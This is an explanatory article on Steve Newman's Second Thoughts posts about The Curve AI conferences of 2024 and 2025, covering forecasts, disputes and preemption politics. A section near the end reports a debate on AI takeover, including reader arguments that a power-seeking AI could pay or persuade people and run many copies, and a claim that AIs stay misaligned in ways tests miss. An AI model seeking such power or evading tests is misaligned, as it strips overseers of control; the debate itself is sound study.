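# Steve Newman's posts on The Curve AI conferences of 2024 and 2025

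## Steve Newman, the two conferences and who wrote what

The Curve is a weekend conference in Berkeley, California, on where artificial intelligence is going and what to do about it. It brings together people who disagree about AI, including staff of the leading AI companies, researchers who fear a catastrophe, government officials, economists, union leaders and journalists. It was first held in November 2024 and again in October 2025. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur best known for the start-up behind Google Docs, heads the nonprofit institute that has run the event since 2025. He also writes Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, which has published his essays on the disputes and a series of pieces by attendees.

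Newman has worked in software for about forty years and has co-founded eight companies, including Writely, a word processor that ran in a web browser. He told Davis Baer in *Founder Interviews* that the idea was to spare people from emailing Word files back and forth. Google bought the company in 2006 and relaunched the product as Google Docs. At Google, by his own account, Newman was technical lead on the company's first database to handle transactions across regions. He then founded Scalyr, which the security company SentinelOne bought in 2021 and whose technology now powers SentinelOne's data platform. In his fellow's profile, the Roots of Progress Institute's *Steve Newman*, he dates his interest in AI to the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, in March 2023. His later argument about automation draws on his experience as an engineer running large software projects.

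The newsletter began as "Am I Stronger Yet?". Newman renamed it Second Thoughts in 2025, in *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, and explained the new title as a promise to let others report each development first. He would then compare their conflicting interpretations, "identifying fundamental questions that underlie disagreements". To show why this was needed, he cited two forecasts that had appeared within weeks of each other. AI 2027, a scenario by a team led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI automating AI research and soon far exceeding human ability. Newman read it as putting superintelligence as little as three years away. "AGI is Still 30 Years Away" was a podcast interview with two researchers from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Newman considered both sources among the best available, but he wrote that he did not understand how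 the two forecasts related to each other, even though he spent a large part of every day following the field.

Some of the difficulty comes from the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which people use in different ways. Newman uses it to mean AI that can cost-effectively replace humans at more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. By this definition, a system that could do everything a lawyer does, but at three times the price, would not count as a replacement for lawyers. AI that took over today's occupations would also fall short if people then moved into new ones that it could not do.

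Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon, such as AI 2027, rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The best-known opposing view is "AI as normal technology", from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They hold that AI's effects will spread only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, however quickly laboratories develop it. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, an account of the 2025 conference, Eli Pariser noted that the view's proponents expect faster progress than people often assume.

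### A conference for people who already think AI matters

The first Curve opened on 22 November 2024, according to a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 352*. It was held at Lighthaven, a cluster of Berkeley houses converted into small meeting spaces. About 220 people came, according to *The Curve 2025* (2025), the Golden Gate Institute for AI's call for applications to the second conference. In that call, the organisers planned for 250 people. The second conference, held on 3–5 October 2025, drew 350, according to Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, a compilation of attendees' comments.

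Accounts of the event often refer to two camps, accelerationists and safety advocates. Accelerationists want developers to build AI faster, with few legal limits. Safety advocates want governments and companies to take precautions now against severe harm from advanced AI. Anton Leicht calls the safety advocates "safetyists" in *A Coalition For The Future*, while less friendly observers call them "doomers" and "decels". Many attendees belonged to neither camp. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Kokotajlo and Kapoor among past participants, but also Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister; the short-story writer Ted Chiang; and Joe Allen of War Room, a right-wing populist programme.

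For the 2025 conference, the organisers admitted people by invitation or application and selected a group with a mix of views, fields and spheres of influence. The Golden Gate Institute for AI wrote that all attendees expect AI to be a transformative technology, are working to shape its course, excel at what they do and argue constructively.

The first of those conditions matters a good deal for anyone who reads the posts as evidence about "the AI debate". It leaves room for people who think the transformation will be slow, pleasant or ruinous, but little room for the many people outside Lighthaven who think there will be no transformation. Even Gary Marcus, the New York University psychologist and critic of the AI industry who is on the list of past participants, expects powerful AI to arrive eventually, though he disputes that today's generative models will get there.

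In an informal poll at the 2025 event, attendees stuck pins in a board to rate AI on a "technological Richter scale", where an 8 stands for inventions on the order of electricity, the car or the internet, a 9 for fire or agriculture, and a 10 for something comparable to the rise of the human species. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Bending the Curve*, counted dozens of votes, most of them around 10 and only one as low as the high 8s. The person who had set up the board replied in the comments that this lone pin was a sample, placed there to show people how to vote, because they had wrongly guessed that some attendees would go lower. Attendees chose whether to vote, so the poll may not represent all 350 of them. Still, with dozens of pins and no genuine vote in the 8s, it seems unlikely that many attendees expected AI to be only as big as the internet.

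The balance between the camps is harder to establish, and it changed between the two years. Casey Newton, a technology journalist who attended in 2024, described the conference in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* as "long on existential dread". Newton did not recall hearing anyone argue that AI development should speed up, and thought the event fell short if it was meant to make the two camps confront each other. Newton still found it highly useful, and was struck by a different divide, between critics who think AI is a sham and critics, many of them working inside the AI companies, who think it is real and dangerous. The critics at The Curve were mostly of the second kind. A year later, Mowshowitz remembered the 2024 conference as billed for doomers against accelerationists. Following a remark by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, he saw the 2025 conference as a meeting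 of Washington and San Francisco. With more policy people attending, the arguments moved towards what governments might do.

### Small rooms and unnamed speakers

The organisers favoured conversation over presentations. They encouraged attendees to skip sessions and talk in twos and threes instead, gave them a roster to help them find one another, and kept the venue open late into the night. The sessions tended to be workshops, debates and on-stage interviews, and after most talks the speaker held an office hour. Pariser recalled that many sessions took place in rooms the size of a living room. He put the average age of attendees in the mid-thirties and said many of the most powerful people there were still in their late twenties.

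One track ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, because the organisers wanted speakers to be able to go beyond their public positions. Pariser warns that some of his sourcing is vague for this reason, and some of his most striking claims come from "a senior lab official" or "one participant". No one outside the room can check these claims against the speaker's record or ask what the speaker stood to gain from them. Other sessions were on the record, and the organisers later put videos of the recorded talks online.

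### The posts and their authors

Newman argued around the time of the first conference that disputes about AI come down to five questions. The posts tied to the event itself all date from 2025 or later. The table lists those from the 2025 cycle, in chronological order as far as their contents allow, along with Newman's own essay, which he announced alongside them.

| When | Post | Author | What it contains |
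|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* | Newman, with help from two colleagues | The institute's purpose and a short account of the 2024 conference |
| Before July 2025 | *The Curve 2025* | The institute, unsigned | Call for applications: format, selection, planned sessions |
| Autumn 2025 | *What I Saw Around The Curve* | Eli Pariser, introduced by Newman | A long report on what people at the 2025 event agreed and disagreed about |
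| Autumn 2025 | An essay with the working title "A Project is Not a Sequence of Tasks" | Newman | Why full automation of software engineering may be further off than it looks |
| Autumn 2025, some weeks after the event | *A Coalition For The Future* | Anton Leicht, with an editorial introduction | The case for a political deal between accelerationists and safety advocates |
| After the guest posts | *Reflections on The Curve* | Eight attendees, compiled by the institute | Short personal impressions |

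Pariser wrote *The Filter Bubble*, a book on how personalised feeds narrow what people see, and co-directs New_ Public, a nonprofit studio that works on online community. Leicht studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Neither works for Newman, and the views in their pieces are their own. In Pariser's post, Newman wrote only an introduction, a few lines of thanks and a notice of what he would publish next. He called the account "full of insights", but that praise doesn't commit him to Pariser's conclusions. According to the note above Leicht's essay, the institute endorses no specific policy proposals.

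The table is missing one post. When the compilation appeared, Second Thoughts counted three earlier posts about the 2025 conference, "each by a different attendee", without naming them. Pariser and Leicht wrote two. The third has not been identified, so Newman may have written it. The wording suggests another guest, since a host would not ordinarily call himself an attendee. Newman's only known piece from the period is the essay on projects, which he announced as musings from his programming career, without mentioning the conference.

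A search also turned up no separate post by Newman reporting on the 2024 conference. He describes it briefly in the announcement of the institute, where he gives the range of topics, from forecasts of AI progress to national security, mentions a debate on legal liability for AI models, and calls the event "a smash success". The Roots of Progress Institute's list of his essays can mislead, because it includes "Reflections on The Curve", which is the 2025 compilation, and other people wrote nearly all of its text.

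On 12 October 2026 the newsletter ran another guest report, *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* by Pariser (2026). The introduction describes leaving that year's event sobered by the amount of work ahead and heartened by how many people seemed ready to do it.

### The host as publisher

Newman has a stake in The Curve's reputation. He is chairman and president of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which calls the conference its flagship annual event, charges for admission and seeks sponsors for it. The institute did not yet exist at the time of the 2024 conference, but when Newman published his description of it, he was about to run the next one. His description quotes four people who enjoyed the conference and no one who didn't. It omits Newton's complaint of one-sidedness, which had been public for months.

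The same caution applies to the compilation. The institute asked "a few" of the 350 attendees for their thoughts and printed contributions from eight, at least four of whom had also spoken at the event. It put some of their phrases in bold and drew out two themes, the first being that people had gained valuable insights and relationships. Several contributors reported unexpected common ground between left and right, or between the hopeful and the fearful. Their reports are good evidence that they found it, but not of how common the experience was among the other 342 attendees, and the institute was unlikely to choose someone who had left annoyed. To its credit, the institute also linked to five outside accounts, including Mowshowitz's, over which it had no control.

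Newman commissioned the other pieces, but Pariser's was already written, and Newman republished it with his permission. Pariser writes warmly about the organisers and much less warmly about some of their guests. He found many of the AI companies' ideas about society ungrounded in politics or history, and he compared the strategy of Anthropic, whose co-founder gave the closing talk, to starting an oil company to get the oil industry regulated. Newman included these criticisms. Judging by what was published, his selection was more favourable to the conference than to the companies whose leaders spoke there.

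## 2024: Newman's case that AI disputes turn on facts

Around the time of the first conference, Newman wrote *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, a Second Thoughts essay on why people who argue about AI make so little headway with one another. It does not mention The Curve, so it is evidence of what Newman thought and not of what anyone said at Lighthaven. The essay is undated, but it quotes a recent remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who named AGI as something he was excited about for 2025. Altman said this in early November 2024, so Newman probably wrote the essay in the last two months of that year. The conference opened on 22 November, so the essay could have come before or after it.

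Newman thinks the quarrel over AI regulation often begins with beliefs about the future that neither side states. Opponents of regulation, he writes, generally seem to expect that AI won't be that big a deal, while people who want precautions think it could soon have a massive impact. Each side's policy makes sense given its own forecast but bewilders people who hold the other one. In the examples Newman starts from, the two sides seem to be arguing about values or motives. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he blames for demoralising society. Daniel Faggella, who writes about the risks of AGI, compares AI companies' talk of safety to oil companies' talk of cutting emissions.

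Newman proposed arguing about the forecasts directly, and he was launching a project called AI Soup to host such discussions. He had some reason to hope that AI disputes do turn on facts, since a meeting of experts can do more about a disputed forecast than about a moral disagreement.

### A Dyson sphere or half a percentage point

Newman first asks how much AI will change the world, and how soon. He shows the spread of opinion with two numbers. In October 2023 Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), gave a 15% chance that an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure, such as a swarm of solar panels around the sun, that captures the sun's whole output. By Newman's figures, it would supply about 20 trillion times as much energy as the world uses today, enough for 40 sextillion people at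 American levels of consumption. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach that level, which would take some 1,500 years at 2% growth a year.

Two months before Christiano's interview, the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual US growth. After ten years, that would leave the economy about 2.5% to 5% larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a noticeable gain but not a strange one.

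A government that expects something like Christiano's future has reason to move quickly to strengthen its cyber defences, prepare for automated warfare, fund alignment work and perhaps pass safety laws. One that expects Cowen's future can treat AI much as it treats other useful technologies.

The two numbers conflict less than they seem to. Cowen gave a best guess, while Christiano gave a 15% chance of an extreme outcome, which means he thought it much more likely that no such AI would exist by 2030. One person could hold both views, expecting modest growth while allowing a small chance of something enormous. Better forecasts of AI won't settle whether that person should plan for the likely future or guard against the unlikely one, because that is a question about how to handle risk.

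The looseness of the term AGI also makes forecasts hard to compare. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that AGI was on course for 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought progress towards it would take decades. Aschenbrenner seems to have in mind a "drop-in remote worker" that can work alone for weeks to complete a project. Narayanan and Kapoor mean a general system that can automate most economically valuable tasks, and they note that the list of such tasks may grow as AI pushes people into new jobs. Newman couldn't tell whether Altman's definition of AGI was as demanding. Different definitions may therefore explain some of the gap between the forecasts.

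Newman splits the rest of the question into smaller ones: whether AI will be able to work in the physical world through robots, whether progress will stall at around human level, and whether slow adoption, scarce resources or regulation will hold back growth. He tried the method himself in January 2025 in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, which described a slow path and a fast path to AGI and listed signs to watch for in 2025 and 2026 that would help tell them apart. Such a list is the most useful part of his approach, because two people who disagree can settle beforehand what would change their minds. The fast path required, among other things, continued gains in reasoning, AI agents that worked in practice, and several major technical breakthroughs. Even on that path, he thought transformative AGI was unlikely before 2028 unless several unexpected breakthroughs came at once.

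### Warnings and rivals

A second dispute concerns whether a catastrophe could come without warning. Newman's examples are an engineered pandemic, a "flash war" that escalates at machine speed, and an AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to seize power. The dispute arose in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The blogger Scott Alexander compared one objection to the bill with opposing nuclear safety rules because no plant had yet melted down. Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, objected that the bill would set a precedent for regulating new technologies over "almost entirely speculative risks". He added that he had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for empirical evidence would mean acting too late.

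According to Newman, Ball implicitly predicts that clear evidence of danger will appear while there is still time to react. That depends on questions people can investigate. There may be no time if AI research becomes automated and capabilities jump within weeks, but plenty if smaller incidents come first, such as an attempted pandemic that fizzles out. Newman suspects that many people skip this investigation and reason backwards from whether they want regulation.

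Even people who agree that AI will be enormously powerful disagree about international cooperation. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can rapidly improve itself, a country might go from AGI to superintelligence so quickly that a three-month lead would be decisive, since a superintelligence might disable an enemy's whole arsenal. Two countries that had agreed to slow down would each have a huge incentive to break the agreement just when it mattered, so he wants the United States and its allies to race ahead and then negotiate from overwhelming strength. *A Narrow Path*, a policy proposal aimed at averting human extinction, treats the race itself as the danger. It argues that development by one country would provoke others, and that only a coalition building the technology jointly, with mutual guarantees, would be stable. Newman writes that there is a case for a sprint if cooperation is impossible,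 but that otherwise a sprint needlessly destabilises the world.

Aschenbrenner doesn't fit neatly into Newman's thesis as first stated. He wants to develop AI quickly because he expects it to matter enormously. Belief in imminent, world-changing AI can lead people to call for restraint or speed, depending on what they think rival governments will do. Newman's opening contrast between people who expect little from AI and people who expect a lot doesn't account for this, though his longer list of questions can.

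### One power or many, and the standing of AIs

Newman also asks whether the world would be safer with one dominant power or with several. The dominant power might be a country, an international organisation or an AI. People who favour a single power fear arms races, and fear that once everyone has powerful AI, a terrorist or a disturbed individual will use it to build a bomb. People who favour several powers fear that a single power would become corrupt, or that an AI in charge would pursue the wrong goals, with nobody left to resist it.

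The underlying factual question is whether technology will favour attack or defence. If defence is easier, many countries can hold powerful AI and each can protect itself, which supports development by several countries in parallel. If attack is easier, a single rogue system might overpower all its rivals by surprise, which supports either a race to build powerful AI first or a single international project. Newman thinks that views on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, depend mostly on this same question and on how likely a catastrophe is.

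His last question is whether AIs should have rights. Newman says people generally agree that today's chatbots don't have feelings, but there is no consensus about future systems that are aware of themselves and pursue goals. If such systems were moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare counts for its own sake, shutting one down might be murder, and forcing it to do constant unpleasant work might be cruel. Some people conclude that it would be better not to build them. In Second Thoughts, Newman adds that companies train chatbots not to express emotions, which seems harmless now, but that doing the same to a sentient AI would be like torturing a slave into always claiming to prefer slavery. It would also destroy some of the evidence, since nobody could then take the system's reports about itself at face value.

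Newman concedes that facts may never settle this question, unlike the other four, "even in hindsight", so one of his five questions of fact may not be a factual question.

### Agreeing on the forecast

The thesis can also fail if people who agree on every forecast still want different policies. Suppose two legislators agree that a safety law would cost 1% of a year's national output and lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. They also agree on how many people the catastrophe would kill. On a simple weighing of costs and expected benefits, the law is worth passing if the catastrophe would be worse than losing a full year's output. But forecasts can't settle how much output a life is worth, or whether to count the people who would never be born. One legislator might also reject the calculation, on the principle that the state should restrict a business only when it has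 evidence of harm.

Ball's objection rests partly on that principle. Newman is right that it also depends on a forecast that there will be time to react. But Ball worries about the precedent too, because he expects many promising technologies in the coming decade and doesn't want legislators to regulate them all on speculation. Someone could share Alexander's estimate of the danger from AI and still accept that argument, or share Ball's estimate and reject it, because the disagreement would be about who bears the burden of proof when evidence is thin.

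Newman allows for some of this. He writes that disagreements sometimes come from conflicting values, sometimes from one party being wrong, and "often" from an unstated assumption about the future. He offers no count to support "often", and the essay's evidence is a handful of quotations that he chose. The objection weakens his diagnosis more than his advice, because asking what a writer must believe for a policy to make sense is a good habit even when the answer includes a moral belief.

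### Two readings of one curve

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) explain such disputes differently from Newman. They consider only whether AGI will transform society, not whether that would be good or bad, so their argument bears mainly on the question Newman puts first. They argue that experts disagree on that question less because of the technology than because they differ over whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress as a whole accelerates or levels off. Fisher and Severini hold that none of the available answers can be scientifically proven.

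Their best illustration is a long dispute between Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge in the 2040s, and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the record of technological progress, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. The record doesn't settle the matter. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where N is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the rate at the start. When N has reached a tenth of K, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which is easy to miss in noisy data. At that stage an observer can hardly tell the S-curve from an exponential, or a low ceiling from a high one.

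The same dispute also partly supports Newman. In the early 2000s, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Nobody could have proved him wrong at the time, but Fisher and Severini point out that use has since reached about 92% in the United States. Most of Newman's questions also seem to be ones that later events will settle, and he implies this when he calls moral status unresolvable even in hindsight. But governments have to choose a policy before the answers are known, and until then people rely on temperament and philosophy. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 over fears about the technology, once attributed his worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed".

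Some skeptics would also decline Newman's invitation to compare forecasts, because they doubt that long-range forecasts mean much. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years for roughly this reason. Experts also can't simply discover whether international cooperation is feasible, because the answer depends partly on what governments believe. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to develop it first. If enough governments share Aschenbrenner's forecast that nobody will keep an agreement, they will help make it true.

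Fisher and Severini base their conclusions on a close reading of prominent writers, and did not survey or interview the experts whose disagreement they explain. They argue convincingly that philosophical assumptions shape forecasts, but it remains unknown how much of the disagreement comes from those assumptions rather than from ordinary differences over evidence.

### Newton's account of the 2024 conference

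Casey Newton's report on the first Curve is another test of Newman's thesis. Newton listed whether to slow AI development down or speed it up among the event's questions, but recalled plenty of dread and no calls to speed up. Newton was struck instead by the divide between critics who dismiss AI as a sham and critics who fear it. That divide is largely factual in Newman's sense. According to Platformer, the skeptics believe that large language models cannot reach superintelligence, that scaling them up brings diminishing returns, and that the companies will probably never recover their investment.

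Newton responded by pointing out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by December 2024 and that GPT-4 had correctly answered the prompts Gary Marcus once used to expose earlier models' weaknesses. Marcus replied that newer models often learn the exact examples he has published but still fail on slight variations, which anyone can check by writing new ones.

Yet Marcus and Newton agreed on one important policy, a dedicated regulator for AI. Marcus had predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out", while Newton expected AI to transform human life. On Newman's account, such different forecasts should have led them to support different policies.

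Newton's impression is limited evidence of what the 220 guests believed, because it comes from the sessions and conversations that one journalist happened to join. Hard Fork, the podcast Newton hosts with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, promoted its segment on the event by saying that existential doom was on everyone's mind. This adds Roose as a second witness, though hardly an independent one. The guests included at least one prominent opponent of SB 1047, Dean Ball. In the Golden Gate Institute for AI's call for the next conference, the policy consultant Dave Kasten says the event helped him understand the thinking of people as far apart as Kokotajlo and Ball. But someone can oppose a particular safety bill without calling for faster AI development, so Newton could have listened to Ball and still reported accurately.

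A careful poll of the guests would not have solved the problem either. Fisher and Severini criticise the expert surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used to forecast human-level AI, because about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who attend a conference on AGI already think the subject is worth their time. The Curve's organisers also choose whom to admit, so a poll there would be poor evidence of opinion among AI researchers, let alone the public. It could identify positions that informed people hold, but not how common those positions are.

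This selection of guests makes the conference a poor place to observe the divide Newman thought most important, between people who expect little from AI and people who expect a great deal. It is more useful for finding what else they disagree about. The Golden Gate Institute for AI listed both accelerationists and safety advocates among the guests for 2026, and again described them all as expecting AI to be transformative. That word is loose enough that two people who use it may be decades apart on timing or disagree about whether there would be any warning before a disaster. But if guests who agree on those points as well still want opposite laws, they must disagree about something other than the forecast.

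## 2025: where the attendees agreed and where they split

At the October 2025 conference, people with opposed views of AI's long-term future compared forecasts and found they expected much the same for the next few years. They disagreed about what would follow and whether a political deal could hold.

### Shared forecasts for the next few years

Pariser described a session in which Kapoor and Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, discussed what they agreed on. Both thought that the coding tasks AI could do on its own might quadruple in size within a year. Both expected AI revenue to keep growing exponentially, perhaps reaching $60–70 billion a year in 2026. They also saw a wide gap between rapid progress in the lab and use in the outside world.

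The revenue forecast is hard to score. Pariser doesn't say whether it covered one company, the leading laboratories or the whole industry, and nobody will have full-year accounts for 2026 until 2027. "A year" could mean either revenue earned over the calendar year or the annual rate reached by December. If revenue triples smoothly over twelve months and ends at a rate of $65 billion a year, the total earned is only about $39 billion. A company's latest annualised figure therefore wouldn't be enough to confirm the forecast.

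In July 2025, before that year's Curve, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop run by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looking for strong near-term disagreements, and found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini later drew on conversations at The Curve, CSET and elsewhere to draft a joint statement, which the two camps revised until it represented their views. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, they agree that by 2027 or 2028 AI could outscore expert humans on the benchmarks companies were reporting when the piece was written, but that at the end of 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.

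Neither camp expected "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, before 2029, though the AI 2027 camp only barely agreed. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, and two co-authors gave 2033 and 2035. In April their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031, so the gap between the camps had narrowed partly because the AI 2027 camp had moved to later estimates.

Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with AI 2027 about what benchmark scores show. They think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, so a model could fix every bug in a software test and still be unable to replace a software engineer. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between scores and real work but considers it smaller, and treats some tests of research tasks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

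Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who attended, gave an example of the gap between laboratory and workplace in his newsletter, Understanding AI. Lee points out that in a study by MIT researchers, 95% of companies' pilots of custom-built AI tools failed, but 40% of pilots using general-purpose models succeeded. Skeptics often cite the 95% figure as the failure rate for all AI pilots. Lee expects adoption to take years or decades, as it did with the electric motor. Motors went on sale in the 1880s but didn't become common in factories until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign the buildings.

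The economist Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complained that many people publish dates for powerful AI but few forecast its effects on output, wages or employment. The existing forecasts differ enormously. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.06% extra growth a year effectively assumes that AI gets no better, while in a model from Epoch AI, the world economy grows tenfold by the time of full automation in 2034. Even the AI 2027 team, according to Pariser, wasn't confident that AI would contribute 1% of GDP by 2028. Mowshowitz objected that investment in AI had already overtaken predictions of a boost of half a point or one point a year. But spending on data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using them, so it is weak evidence against the skeptics.

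Most people Pariser heard thought that AI was already displacing entry-level workers. One of them had co-written "Canaries in the Coal Mine", which found falling employment among such workers in occupations exposed to AI. A revised version, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarised in August 2026, found no widespread displacement but an employment gap for young workers that had widened to 19%. That supports the attendees' view of entry-level jobs, but not yet their expectation of significant, broader disruption within three to five years.

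### The split over self-improvement

Kapoor and Kokotajlo disagreed about recursive self-improvement. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 side predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and make current arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is a long way off, if it happens at all. In their view, developers can't build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because the system would have to learn from contact with the real world, which takes time. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that achieving self-improvement would make this more likely.

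This is the kind of factual dispute that Newman hoped to find, and the two camps have been working on measurements that would show early which future is coming. But they may not agree on much more than that. The companion guide to AI as Normal Technology explains why a "middle ground" with AI 2027 is hard to find.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, took a position between the two. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*, he expected AI to replace research engineers, who implement and test other people's ideas, within three to seven years. He did not expect that, within five to ten years, it would fully replace the researchers who come up with the ideas. Full replacement matters to his reasoning because an ever-accelerating loop requires removing people altogether. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed,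 the project could go at most ten times faster, however good the AI became.

Over dinner, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, summarised Lambert as believing that better tools and the rising cost of computing would roughly cancel out, giving steady progress. Lambert thought this left out the effect of growing complexity. Models now need tools, products and elaborate systems to serve them, and he expects this to slow progress too. A reader replied that AI might be especially good at such tedious engineering, in which case complexity would slow progress less than Lambert expects.

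### Toner on jagged abilities

Helen Toner, who leads CSET, questioned another assumption behind many fast forecasts, that AI's weak points will go away as it improves. Its abilities are "jagged", meaning that a model may do one task easily and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a transcript of her talk, Toner says that the best models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

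Toner offers four reasons why this may last. Developers can train a model intensively where they can check its answers, as in mathematics and code, but nobody can quickly grade a business strategy. A programmer can paste a code base into a model, whereas a colleague of Toner's who manages grants relies on awkward web portals, outdated guidance and knowing whom to call. Some users, such as the military, also have opponents who will try to trick their AI, which a scientist does not. Finally, some work that seems mental depends on being there in person. A planner may need to walk through a venue, and an experienced chemist advising a colleague by video draws on decades of handling equipment.

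Pariser wrote that jaggedness might be "a permanent state of affairs", a stronger claim than Toner's. Toner thinks AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things and could be very disruptive long before that. She objects to skipping ahead to the end of the trend, because the order in which abilities arrive affects safety work and who gains or loses power. If progress were even, people could wait for better AI before using it for cyberdefence or alignment research, but if it is uneven, they may need to push those uses forward now so that they don't lag behind the dangerous ones.

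One counterargument is that automated AI researchers would fix the weak spots, and Toner allowed that this might be right. Mowshowitz agreed with her that jaggedness is mostly good news, but doubted that AI would stay below human level in important areas for as long as one might hope. Toner gave no dates, so the two may disagree less than they seem to.

### Lee and Shlegeris on takeover

Pariser also watched Lee debate Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety advocate. According to Mowshowitz, the question was whether AI agents will be hard to keep under control. Lee disputed that intelligence alone would let a superintelligence take over the world. He argued that the world is chaotic, so even a brilliant plan can go wrong for reasons nobody could foresee. Other AIs, perhaps slightly less intelligent but still vigilant, would also be trying to stop the superintelligence. Pariser found Lee compelling,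 but says he was already more sympathetic to people who think the future can't be predicted. He doesn't report Shlegeris's answers. Mowshowitz, who went to another talk instead, had expected the debate to be one-sided, presumably in Shlegeris's favour.

People who take the danger seriously have answered both of Lee's points elsewhere. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay that uses pinball as an example of chaos, wrote that intelligence is more about steering events than predicting them. People can't forecast the weather far ahead, but they prepare for whatever comes, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball where it can be controlled. A commenter at Understanding AI cited fusion reactors, where fast but not very smart control systems contain a chaotic plasma.

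These examples show that some chaotic systems can be controlled, but not that an AI attempting a takeover would find it easy to control a society. Engineers build a reactor around its control system, while a society would adapt to resist.

Another reader at Understanding AI saw no reason why other companies' AIs would prevent one AI from taking over. The reader argued that an AI seeking money or power could pay or persuade people to act for it, and that millions of copies could work day and night towards one goal. Someone replied in the thread that some problems, such as designing a new rocket, require physical experiments as well as thought.

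Lee's argument about vigilant AIs is the more important of his two, but it works only if those AIs are trustworthy. The joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI 2027 authors supports the safety side on this point. They agree that, on the current trajectory, AIs will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They conclude that people should not give any AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it turns out to be misaligned, a conclusion Lee could also accept.

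### The preemption bargain

Federal preemption, a federal law overriding state AI laws, was the policy question that dominated private conversations, according to Leicht. Attendees discussed a "grand bargain" in which safety advocates would get federal safety rules for the most advanced AI models and accelerationists would get rid of the state laws they detest. Leicht supported the bargain and met few people at The Curve who would have refused it. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district is on the San Francisco Peninsula, told the conference that he expected Congress to pass some form of preemption, though colleagues in close races would probably vote against it.

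Leicht feared that distrust would prevent the deal. Each camp wondered whether the other wanted it, and each was tempted to hold out for a better outcome by outmanoeuvring the other. Many of them had fought on opposite sides over SB 1047. Leicht also thought that as both camps lost influence over the wider debate, some took comfort in a fight they could still win, however small. Leicht argued in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that both camps would lose such a fight, because larger political coalitions would marginalise them once AI became a major public issue.

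Leicht saw reasons for hope and worry in the weeks after the conference. A public call to prohibit superintelligence confirmed many observers' fears about safety advocates, and angry posts about Anthropic and California's AI safety law, SB 53, cast doubt on the accelerationists' willingness to compromise. More hopefully, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote a conciliatory post, and many safety advocates responded in kind. By 26 November 2025 Leicht was writing about what to watch "as the fighting begins".

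A proposal resembling the bargain reached Congress the following June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

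By December 2026 the deal still hadn't displaced the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm gains, though the new Congress might produce a federal standard.

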